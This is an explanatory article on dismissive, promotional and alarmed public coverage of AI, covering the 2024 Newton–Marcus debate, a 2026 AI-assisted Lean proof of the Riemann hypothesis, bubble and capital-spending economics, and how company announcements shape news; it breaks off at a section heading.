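# Dismissal, promotion and alarm in public coverage of AI, and the case for realism

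## What are the three kinds of AI commentary?

Public commentary on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the news reports, opinion columns, newsletters and social media posts in which people explain to non-specialists what the technology does and where it may lead. It grew rapidly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and much of it takes one of three forms. Some writers say that AI is largely fake or that investment in it is a bubble, some promote the technology, and others warn of disaster. Each form is a genre with its own typical claims, sources and tone, though one article may mix several.

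Dismissive coverage claims that AI does not do what its makers say it does, or that the industry is a financial bubble. A bubble exists when investors pay more than later earnings can justify, and one can form even around a technology that works well. For example, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, published on 6 December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are "wildly overrated" and "do not deliver remotely what was initially promised of them".

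Promotional coverage, or boosterism, presents AI products and company claims enthusiastically and does little to test them. The most sweeping examples resemble the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in 2023. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes his belief that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". More often, boosterism is a testimonial. Techdirt's *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* reproduces one from Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company: "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." Even if accurate, such a statement is promotional because the reader has only an interested party's word for it.

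Hype is a narrower term, for claims that go beyond the evidence and attract attention or money. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses Placani's earlier definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and adds that news articles and viral posts help create the excitement they describe. On that account, a reporter who repeats an exaggerated claim from a product launch contributes to hype, even if the reporter doesn't believe it.

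Risk-focused coverage centres on severe future harm from AI, and its critics call it doomerism. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation in the field, said in 2025 that artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) "will be able to destroy us" (also quoted by Oldenburg and Papyshev). This danger is usually called existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as bias, misinformation, job loss and harm to children.

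The two terms do not neatly separate problems by when they occur. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that discrimination will remain a problem for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI may do significant damage within a decade. They also note that some critics use "existential" for threats to the survival of particular people or communities.

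### Four separate questions

Writers in the three genres often fail to address one another's arguments because they are answering different questions, such as whether the technology can do what people claim, whether it is worth what investors are paying, who benefits, and how badly it could go.

Dismissive writers mostly address capability and price, often together. Promoters address capability and tend to assume that profit and general benefit will follow. Those who warn of catastrophe assume great capability, present or future, and ask what damage it could do. None of the three focuses on who benefits, which some critics consider the only question that matters. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* treats the question of whether ChatGPT is useful as a distraction from whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. Blix argues in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling something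 hype is a technical claim about feasibility or fact, and that the political projects behind AI would remain even if all the hype vanished.

An answer to one question rarely settles another. A company can build a product that works and still lose money on it because rivals offer the same thing. Marcus ended his December 2024 essay with a position that spans all three genres. He wrote that a person can doubt that larger LLMs will lead to human-level intelligence, doubt the business model, and still think the tools are already powerful, unreliable and therefore dangerous. By the same reasoning, a person can consistently believe that AI is capable, overpriced and dangerous.

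The questions are partly related. Someone who thinks AI will never get much better has good reason to worry less about extinction, but not to worry less about deepfakes or biased hiring software, which require only existing systems.

### The dispute of December 2024

A quarrel among technology writers made the division explicit. In November 2024 the journalist Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, attended an AI conference in Berkeley. He was struck by the gap between people who criticise AI from outside, in newsletters and on social networks, and people who worry about it from inside the companies and research groups. On 5 December, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he described them as two camps. He wrote that the outsiders thought AI was "fake and sucks" while the insiders thought it was "real and dangerous", and he agreed with the insiders.

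According to Newton, the outsiders believe that LLMs cannot become superintelligent because they predict text and do not understand concepts as people do. They also believe that making LLMs bigger brings shrinking gains, and that the companies may never find a way past these limits. They conclude that Silicon Valley will probably never recoup its investment and that LLMs will fade as NFTs did, the digital collectibles of an earlier craze. Newton countered with ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the industry's plan to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on infrastructure the following year, and uses ranging from detecting tuberculosis in a patient's voice to piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. As evidence of danger, he cited Amazon's chief security officer, who had seen hostile attempts on the company's systems rise from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or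 seven months.

Newton took "real" to mean "a genuine innovation that will likely sustain a large and profitable industry", which combines what AI can do with whether it makes money. Heavy spending shows that investors expect a return, but it is weaker evidence of what the systems can do, and it does not guarantee that return. Newton's practical worry still holds, because people who expect AI to collapse have little reason to prepare for its success. *Nothing To See Here* quotes a later version of this complaint, which the writer Dan Kagan-Kans directed at the political left. If AI is fake, he wrote, "nothing needs to be done except dispel the myth that it is real".

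Marcus was the critic Newton had discussed at length, though Newton conceded that Marcus did not exactly hold the view in question. Marcus called the two camps a "false dichotomy". He wrote that AI was of course real and that he used web search and speech recognition almost every day. His doubts were about LLMs, and he expected human-level AI to arrive eventually by another route. He thought Newton had wrongly assumed that a stupid or overrated system cannot be dangerous, when a system blind to facts is well suited to producing propaganda. He also suspected that some of the achievements on Newton's list came from specialised systems that had little to do with chatbots.

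That last complaint applies well beyond one essay. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that people use "AI" to mean methods, single models, finished applications and imagined future machines, and switch between these meanings without saying so. So two people can disagree about whether "AI works" while thinking of different things.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, objected that doubting what AI can do is itself a way to find its dangers. He said a technology can fail in two ways. It can work as intended but produce unexpected results at large scale, which is the case Newton had in mind, or institutions can come to depend on it while its flaws remain. His example of the second was ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that helps police locate gunfire. In 2012 the *New York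 Times* covered it as a promising tool that raised privacy concerns. In 2024 the paper reported on an audit that found the system wasted New York officers' time. By then police departments had spent millions on it. Karpf argued that if the system had failed only in a laboratory, the company and its investors would have borne the loss. He also wanted commentators to judge failed predictions more harshly the more powerful their backers were.

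The journalist Edward Ongweso (2024) focused mainly on money and power in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*. He thought the two-camp framework was useless because it passed over finances, harms and political economy "in favor of press releases and product launches". In a passage that Marcus reproduced in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Ongweso asked which workplaces were introducing generative AI and why, and what the quarter of a trillion dollars was buying. Weekly user counts don't answer these questions. Newton responded to his critics in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, and according to Karpf, he stood by his framing.

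The educator Benjamin Riley (2024) published the most systematic reply, *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, on 11 December. He sorted the sceptics he knew into eight groups and put Marcus, who fitted several, in a ninth group by himself.

| Group in Riley's taxonomy | What its members generally hold | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | LLMs match patterns well but are limited at reasoning and abstraction | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet |
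| Neuroscientists and linguists | LLMs reproduce the surface of language, which does not show that they understand it | Ev Fedorenko, Kyle Mahowald |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Art and writing express something essential to being human | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig |
| Education sceptics | AI is another overpromised school technology, and students may use it to avoid thinking | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer |
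| The "DAIR wing" | AI is not inevitable, and its harms follow from who holds power | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |
| The "neo-Luddite wing" | The business model is bad and so is the effect on workers | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant |
| The "Princeton school" | AI is useful, harmful in some applications, and not about to kill everyone | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |
| Technical sceptics | People should understand what the systems can and cannot do | Simon Willison, Colin Fraser |
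| Gary Marcus | Scientific, economic and social criticisms together | |

Riley asked of each of the eight groups whether its members believe that AI is fake or that it sucks, and he answered "kind of" only for the neo-Luddites. When he pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton offered Zitron and the publication Pivot to AI, both from the neo-Luddite group. In *11th December 2024*, Willison (2024) accepted his place among the technical sceptics. Riley belongs to the movement he was describing, worked from personal impressions, and admitted to leaving out whole fields, including economics, privacy and military uses. His taxonomy is good evidence that sceptics disagree with one another, but it cannot show how many people hold each view, or how much of the commentary that readers meet comes from the neo-Luddites, the one group that resembles Newton's portrait.

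Newton was also responding to something real. The journalist Max Read observed in early 2025 that Newton and two other columnists with similar complaints, Nate Silver and Ezra Klein, were vague about whom they were answering. He concluded that they were reacting to a dismissive mood on social media, which often annoyed him too. Karpf admitted that a search of his own posts would turn up some version of "AI is fake and it sucks". Dismissal is therefore easier to find in posts and headlines than in anyone's considered opinions, and writers can contribute to it without believing it.

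### Other ways to divide the field

Researchers who study AI news more often speak of narratives or frames. A writer frames a subject by stressing some aspects of it over others, which encourages readers to judge it in a particular way. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examined the frames in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and in 57 interviews with AI professionals. It found three broad debates: whether AI comes from deliberate design or emerges from scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Promoters and alarmed critics oppose each other mainly in the debate about speed.

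The scheme closest to the three genres appeared six weeks before Newton's essay, in an article by Fabrizio Gilardi, Anita Gohdes and three colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. As Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) summarises it, they identified four narratives about generative AI:

- existential risk: future systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results
- effective accelerationism: development should go faster, because the benefits outweigh risks that its supporters consider minimal
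- real, immediate societal risks: current threats such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access deserve priority over speculative ones
- balanced risks: governments should address existential and immediate risks together.

The existential risk narrative corresponds roughly to risk-focused coverage, and accelerationism to promotional coverage. None of the four narratives fits dismissive coverage, such as a column arguing that chatbots do not work or that AI shares will crash, so the three-part division is more useful for that kind of text.

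In a content analysis, researchers code many texts by fixed rules and count the results, so their categories limit what they can find. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders sorted Swedish articles by whether the core argument concerned a long-term risk, a short-term risk or no risk. An article accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette counted as long-term, and one about racial bias in police facial recognition counted as short-term. Most articles contained no core argument about risk. With only those labels, an admiring product story and a column calling chatbots useless would probably both count as no risk.

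A survey experiment instead measures how people respond. Researchers show different texts to randomly assigned groups and compare the groups' answers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used this method to compare the effects of doomsday predictions with those of warnings about present problems such as bias.

The three-part division leaves out critics of AI's immediate harms. Their split from those who fear extinction predates Newton's essay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues recount that it drew more than 30,000 signatures and also sharp criticism from other researchers, who thought it favoured speculative dangers over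 harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues reject the picture of two hostile camps, since people on both sides want regulation and distrust the companies, but they find a real disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control.

Oldenburg and Papyshev count these critics as one of three groups, alongside accelerationists and people who fear extinction, and leave out dismissers. Their example is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru. It wants technology to serve marginalised communities and supports refusing harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. News guides also group the commentary differently. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, lists doomers, accelerationists and a cautious corporate middle, but omits dismissers and critics of immediate harms. McQue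 (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices instead of two sides.

Luccioni and LaCroix show why such critics are hard to classify. Like dismissive writers, they distrust the industry's promises, but they also believe that AI is doing serious damage, and they point to the strain that data centres put on local electricity and water supplies. They regard talk of extinction as a diversion that helps the companies. Calling their work dismissive would hide the damage they describe, but they don't belong with the risk-focused writers either, since they argue against that group. They are best treated as a fourth group because their main concern is who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it.

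## What do people mean when they say AI is fake or a bubble?

Dismissive coverage often combines two claims. The technical claim is that AI systems only imitate intelligence, fail on whole classes of problem, and will soon stop improving. The financial claim is that the AI industry is a bubble. The two claims need different evidence. A mathematical proof produced by an AI system can count against the technical claim, but the financial claim depends on revenue, costs and prices.

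### The technical claim

The best-known version of the imitation argument comes from the linguist Emily Bender. In a 2021 paper, she, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together according to patterns in their training text, without reference to what the words mean. A year earlier, Bender and Alexander Koller had made a similar point with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a clever octopus taps the line. It learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually it can impersonate one of the two. But the octopus has never seen anything on land, so when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

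Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They treat "AI" as a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of software. In their view, chatbots seem intelligent because people are used to fluent language coming from a mind, so readers supply the meaning themselves.

Marcus's argument is more about performance. In his December 2024 reply to Newton, he distinguished between a model that gets a particular example right and one that has stopped making that kind of error. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published a list of failures by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning. Later models could answer the published examples, but he presumed that these had entered the training data, in which case correct answers would not necessarily show better reasoning. He wrote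 that none of the underlying weaknesses had been "remotely robustly solved".

Some critics also predict that progress will stall. Marcus said he would bet on shrinking returns from LLMs "now or very soon", though he wouldn't bet the species on it, and he expected human-level AI to need hybrid systems in which an LLM is one tool among many. The technology critic Paris Marx went further in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person across most tasks, little more than a "sci-fi dream", and saw little reason to think generative AI would improve exponentially for ever. Few people need to dispute that last claim, since it could be true even if the systems kept improving rapidly for another ten years.

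### What the Riemann proof changes

The strongest evidence against the technical claim comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

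The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) also reports successes on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had released a solution in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

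Memorisation cannot explain the Riemann result, because there was no published proof to memorise. Enthusiasts also did not pick the problem after the fact. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting the ambition to have AI solve it. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when the hypothesis would be settled was 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who argues that after earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had named this one in advance as a warning sign.

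Two parts of the technical case are therefore wrong. Systems built on LLMs can produce correct reasoning that nobody had published before, and their progress did not stall after 2024. Bender could still be right about meaning, since producing a proof doesn't settle whether a system's words refer to anything. But people can no longer use the parrot description to predict what a system will be unable to do, which was the point of the octopus and the bear. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked about this in a headline, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), then had to add a note because many people on social media thought he was insulting the models.

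Marcus (2026) responded within two days in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calling the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but giving reasons not to generalise from it. One was that Alpöge had steered the work for months, and that current AI could not have done it alone. This is a fair correction to posts that gave the AI all the credit. In Alpöge's own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But expert guidance is not always necessary. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted the proof with the several hundred results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a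 single prompt.

Marcus also compared the proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little outside chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, so the comparison suits Lean, a specialised tool, better than it suits Claude, a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and letters. Häggström points to tremendous advances in two other fields, software engineering and cybersecurity, over the previous year.

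In all three fields, though, a machine can often test whether an answer is right, and this supports the best of Marcus's arguments. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on formal verification would help mathematics more than other subjects. Suppose a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and that its errors are independent. If nobody checks its work, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If a checker such as Lean catches every mistake and the system can try again, it will nearly always finish. A contract negotiation has no such checker, so a person has to look for the mistakes, which sometimes takes almost as long as doing the work.

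Yudkowsky starts from the same observation but reaches a much more alarming conclusion. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Marcus thinks most valuable work is too open-ended for those methods. They therefore disagree about how much work a machine can test, and a proof in pure mathematics is little evidence either way.

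Uneven reliability is the strongest part of the technical case. Zitron puts it most forcefully in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0*, arguing that models guess at the ideal output, that hallucinations (confident false statements) are therefore a mathematical certainty, and that "you can't really rely on it to do anything". The first two points may well be true of any system that works by prediction, but the last doesn't follow from them. Whether an unreliable system is useful depends on how often it is wrong, how much harm its errors do, and how easily someone can catch them.

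A more modest objection is that the proof itself is almost unreadable, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke and the real length was about 60,000. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but it may take them years to explain why.

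### The financial claim

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, is the leading advocate of the view that AI is a bubble. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* describes him as the most widely cited AI sceptic its author had seen, and judges that his forecasts were wrong. He set out his argument again in July 2026, and its structure can be assessed separately from the quality of his forecasts.

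Zitron writes that OpenAI and Anthropic account for at least 89% of all AI revenue and 90% of the demand for computing power. He says both companies sell subscriptions below cost and depend on investors, from whom they have together raised more than $200 billion in six months. Many of their customers are unprofitable start-ups, or large firms that let staff experiment freely and have now begun to cap spending. He puts the whole industry's 2026 revenue at barely $100 billion. He therefore argues that journalists and investors have mistaken the construction of data centres for demand from customers. The builders have borrowed heavily, and if the two companies run short of money, the lenders will be left with buildings full of chips that nobody wants to rent.

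Even Zitron grants that "LLMs are real and do some things". He still uses the technical claim to support the financial one, because he expects companies to stop paying for a product that makes mistakes. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* observes that he has repeatedly declared over two years that the boom had peaked, changing his arguments but not his conclusion. The borrowing and the reliance on a few buyers would be worrying even if the products worked perfectly.

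Some of Zitron's claims looked weaker after Anthropic published its finances. On 26 October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Zitron had written that both firms lose billions a year "with no end in sight". Headlines seemed to support him, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. But Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains that most of that loss was a non-cash change in the accounting value of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. Without that item and several others, including pay in shares, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. It also took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent. In the second quarter it earned $11.6 billion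 in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing.

Other figures in the same filing support Zitron's argument better. Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity and equipment, and it cannot cancel 70% of them by value, or about $441 billion. That equals nine and a half years of revenue at the second-quarter rate. Revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, so the contracts may be manageable, but the company must pay for the ones it cannot cancel even if it has too few customers.

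### How much revenue the spending needs

A company that spends $100 on chips and expects them to last five years records a cost of $20 a year. Its customers must also cover electricity, staff and other running costs. If half of revenue remains after those, the chips have to bring in $40 a year to break even. In general:

break-even revenue per year = amount spent ÷ (useful life in years × share of revenue left after running costs)

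The answer depends heavily on how long the chips last. If they last three years instead of five, break-even revenue rises from $40 to $67. The formula also leaves out the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders expect on their money. At an illustrative 8% a year, recovering $100 over five years takes about $25 a year, which raises break-even revenue from $40 to $50.

The assumption that half remains is only a round number. Anthropic kept slightly more than half of its second-quarter revenue after paying for computing, but that bill already includes rent on other companies' chips. Amazon's cloud division, a closer comparison, kept 39% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit after deducting depreciation on its equipment. Its share before that deduction was higher, so half may be too low for an established cloud business.

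Four companies do most of the spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and servers, at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. A Chinese report on the same results, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), gives their cloud revenue and free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure.

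| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Cloud revenue, third quarter (growth in a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | $46.0 billion (39%) |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion (103%) |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | $33.2 billion (48%) |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | No comparable cloud business |

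The four plans total about $730 billion. If all of it went on chips with a five-year life, it would have to produce $292 billion in revenue a year for five years. That figure is somewhat too high, because buildings last longer. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost, and spreading the remaining fifth over twenty years lowers the requirement to about $250 billion a year. Including an 8% cost of capital raises the all-chips estimate to about $365 billion a year. These figures cover only one year's spending, and the companies also spent heavily in 2025 and expect to do so again in 2027.

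By comparison, the three cloud businesses in the table took in about $110 billion in the third quarter, roughly $39 billion more than a year earlier. An increase of that size in every quarter would add $157 billion in revenue over a full year. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, which by the same rule needed $100 billion a year. Recent growth would comfortably cover that, but sales would have to grow by much more to cover the spending of 2026.

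The comparison is rough because much cloud revenue has nothing to do with AI, some of the growth came from data centres built in 2025, and Meta earns its return by selling more effective advertising. Zitron's total of $100 billion for the whole industry would make the gap much wider. But any such total goes out of date quickly, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters.

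Negative cash flow is weaker evidence of trouble than it looks, because a company pays for a data centre at the start and collects from customers over many years. 王 makes this point and also cites a forecast from the rating agency S&P Global that free operating cash flow at six of the biggest spenders will be negative in 2026 and 2027, and may not recover until 2029. Late deliveries partly explain Microsoft's better result, since the company had planned to spend about $5 billion more in the quarter.

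A harder problem is that nobody outside the industry can tell how much of the demand is independent. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on cloud computing, and the cloud provider uses the money to buy chips. Through this circular financing, the cloud provider and the chipmaker each report $10 billion in sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres, and now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about it.

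The European Central Bank (ECB) raised the same concern in November. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge and that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", though it accepts that AI may deliver large productivity gains. According to Croucher, the review also cites forecasts that America's biggest technology firms could invest about $5.5 trillion by 2030, and warns that a boom built on debt may end in overbuilding and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy. The ECB conceded that earnings at the largest cloud companies had so far broadly kept pace with expectations, but was concerned about what would happen if they stopped doing so. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the ECB's view that "a shift in the AI narrative" could bring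 an abrupt fall in prices.

### One claim without the other

The ECB's position makes sense only if the technical and financial claims are separate. A company's earnings depend on competition, costs and timing as well as on whether its product works, so both claims can be true, both can be false, or either can be true without the other.

| | Assets overpriced | Assets not overpriced |
|---|---|---|
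| **Technology works** | British railway shares in 1845; many internet and telecom shares in early 2000 | AI shares in November 2026, in the view of the analyst Dan Ives |
| **Technology does not work** | Generative AI, in Zitron's view, apart from some limited uses | A failed product at a company whose other businesses justify its share price |

The bottom right-hand cell is the least familiar, but large companies often abandon products without becoming bad investments. The AI industry would be hard to place there at late-2026 share prices, which assume enormous future earnings. Showing that the models were useless would therefore also show that the shares were overpriced, which may be why dismissive writers so readily combine the two claims. But a crash in AI shares would not show that the models were useless.

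Both kinds of evidence appeared in the same week of November 2026. The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Alpöge released the Riemann proof that Friday. Marcus noted that the proof barely moved Anthropic's shares in after-hours trading, and quoted Google DeepMind's Sébastien Krier, who said that solving an old problem in pure mathematics "does not immediately widen Anthropic's operating margins".

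Some commentators took the fall as proof of a bubble. The economist Dean Baker welcomed the fall in *The AI Bubble* (2026), arguing that a bubble sends money to the wrong places and does more damage the longer it lasts. But share prices can fall for reasons that have little to do with AI's prospects. Croucher lists several, including rising interest rates and a personal scandal that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. When US government bonds pay nearly 5%, investors will pay less for profits that may be ten years away. Nvidia's shares fell 23% that week even though its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion.

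*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) compares the 2026 falls in share prices with those of 2000, measuring each share from its high to the end of 2000 or to late November 2026. Intel fell 60% in 2000 and 64% in 2026, while Nvidia fell 62% and 48%. The falls are similar, but Nvidia's later history shows that a fall is weak evidence about any single company. Anyone who bought Nvidia shares at their 2000 high and kept them made a fortune, because the company's later earnings more than justified the price.

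Most investors in earlier booms did worse, even when they were right about the technology. By the 1840s railways clearly worked. The line between Liverpool and Manchester had carried passengers since 1830 and paid good dividends. During the British railway mania, investors subscribed for shares in hundreds of new lines, usually paying a small deposit and owing the rest in instalments. Share prices peaked in 1845. As the companies built the lines, they demanded the instalments, many shareholders had to sell to pay them, and competing lines divided the traffic. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their value. In the same years the network grew from roughly 2,000 miles to about 6,000, and the country used it for generations.

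The dot-com crash followed a similar course. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq fell by more than three-quarters, and it did not regain its peak until 2015, though the internet grew throughout. Croucher recalls the telecom companies that laid networks for it in the late 1990s. Their investment soared, and many bankruptcies followed. Demand eventually caught up with the networks, but many of the companies that built them did not survive. Cisco, which made much of the equipment, lost about $1 billion in its 2001 financial year and was profitable again the next, but its shares did not pass their 2000 high until December 2025.

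Zitron rejects the dot-com comparison because he thinks the AI boom will leave no useful infrastructure behind. He overstates this, since the buildings and their power connections will last for decades. But on Tully's figures those account for only about a fifth of the cost, and most of the rest goes on chips that companies replace after a few years. Railway track and buried cable remained usable until customers came, but if demand for AI arrives two years late, a chip with a five-year life will already have lost 40% of its book value. Investors in AI data centres therefore depend more on good timing than railway or telecom investors did, although the largest of them can draw on profits from advertising, shopping and software.

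## How does promotional coverage of AI come about?

AI companies need investors and customers, so they benefit from enthusiastic coverage. Journalists write most of that coverage, usually without meaning to advertise anything. It often becomes promotional because the company decides when to announce a result, which reporters hear about it first and which experts are available to explain it, while reporters have little time or expertise to test the claim.

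### From announcement to story

A company gains a lot by choosing when to announce a result. In July 2025 the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, asked AI companies to keep their results private until 28 July. Edwards (2025) reports in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that an OpenAI researcher announced a gold-medal performance nine days early. The first company to announce supplies the only account available at the time, and a reporter who waits for confirmation publishes after readers have lost interest.

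Competition between companies shortens the time further. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began work on its Navier–Stokes proof on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two other famous problems had been solved. A week later, its executives presented the proof to reporters on a call.

Companies also give some reporters early access. Under an embargo, a reporter agrees not to publish before a set hour, which leaves time to consult outsiders. An exclusive goes to one outlet, which then has a reason to treat the news as important. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) ran as an exclusive and quoted Anthropic's staff and one of the new partners. The partner may have been sincere, but it had just agreed to work with Anthropic, so it was not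 a neutral judge of the company's products.

In June 2026 Anthropic livestreamed its own science briefing, at which a journalist from the health publication STAT moderated a conversation between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one of the scientists behind the drug Ozempic. Reporters can still be sceptical of such events. The trade publication R&D World concluded that Anthropic was not really a drug developer and was trying to look like one to potential customers.

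Executives can also bypass reporters by writing opinion pieces. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026), who co-founded a technology company, promised Fortune readers "the most magical age in human history" and accused people who warn about AI of having something to sell.

Testing a claim is the hardest step, because the company often holds the information needed to test it. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described ten solved problems and put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt without success. Ten solutions from ten attempts would suggest a very different system from ten from a thousand, and reporters could not have learned from the paper which was the case.

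Sometimes a promotional claim is wrong. In October 2025 OpenAI's vice president for science posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, then deleted the post. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) explained that the model had found existing answers online. Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier", but within a year the company's models were solving open problems by the hundred. An exaggerated claim is weak evidence about the technology, even when it is good evidence about the person who made it.

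Outlets can differ in how they cover a test designed by outsiders. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten research-level problems. Scientific American described the results as lukewarm and quoted several outside experts, some of whom thought the models had struggled, while a mathematician at the Sorbonne said his colleagues were in shock. eWeek covered the same test under the headline "OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems". Its article, which had first run in a sister publication's newsletter, mentioned that OpenAI had originally claimed six solutions and withdrawn one. The score in the headline was right, but the problems were not impossible, because the mathematicians had chosen ones they could solve themselves.

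### Who gets quoted

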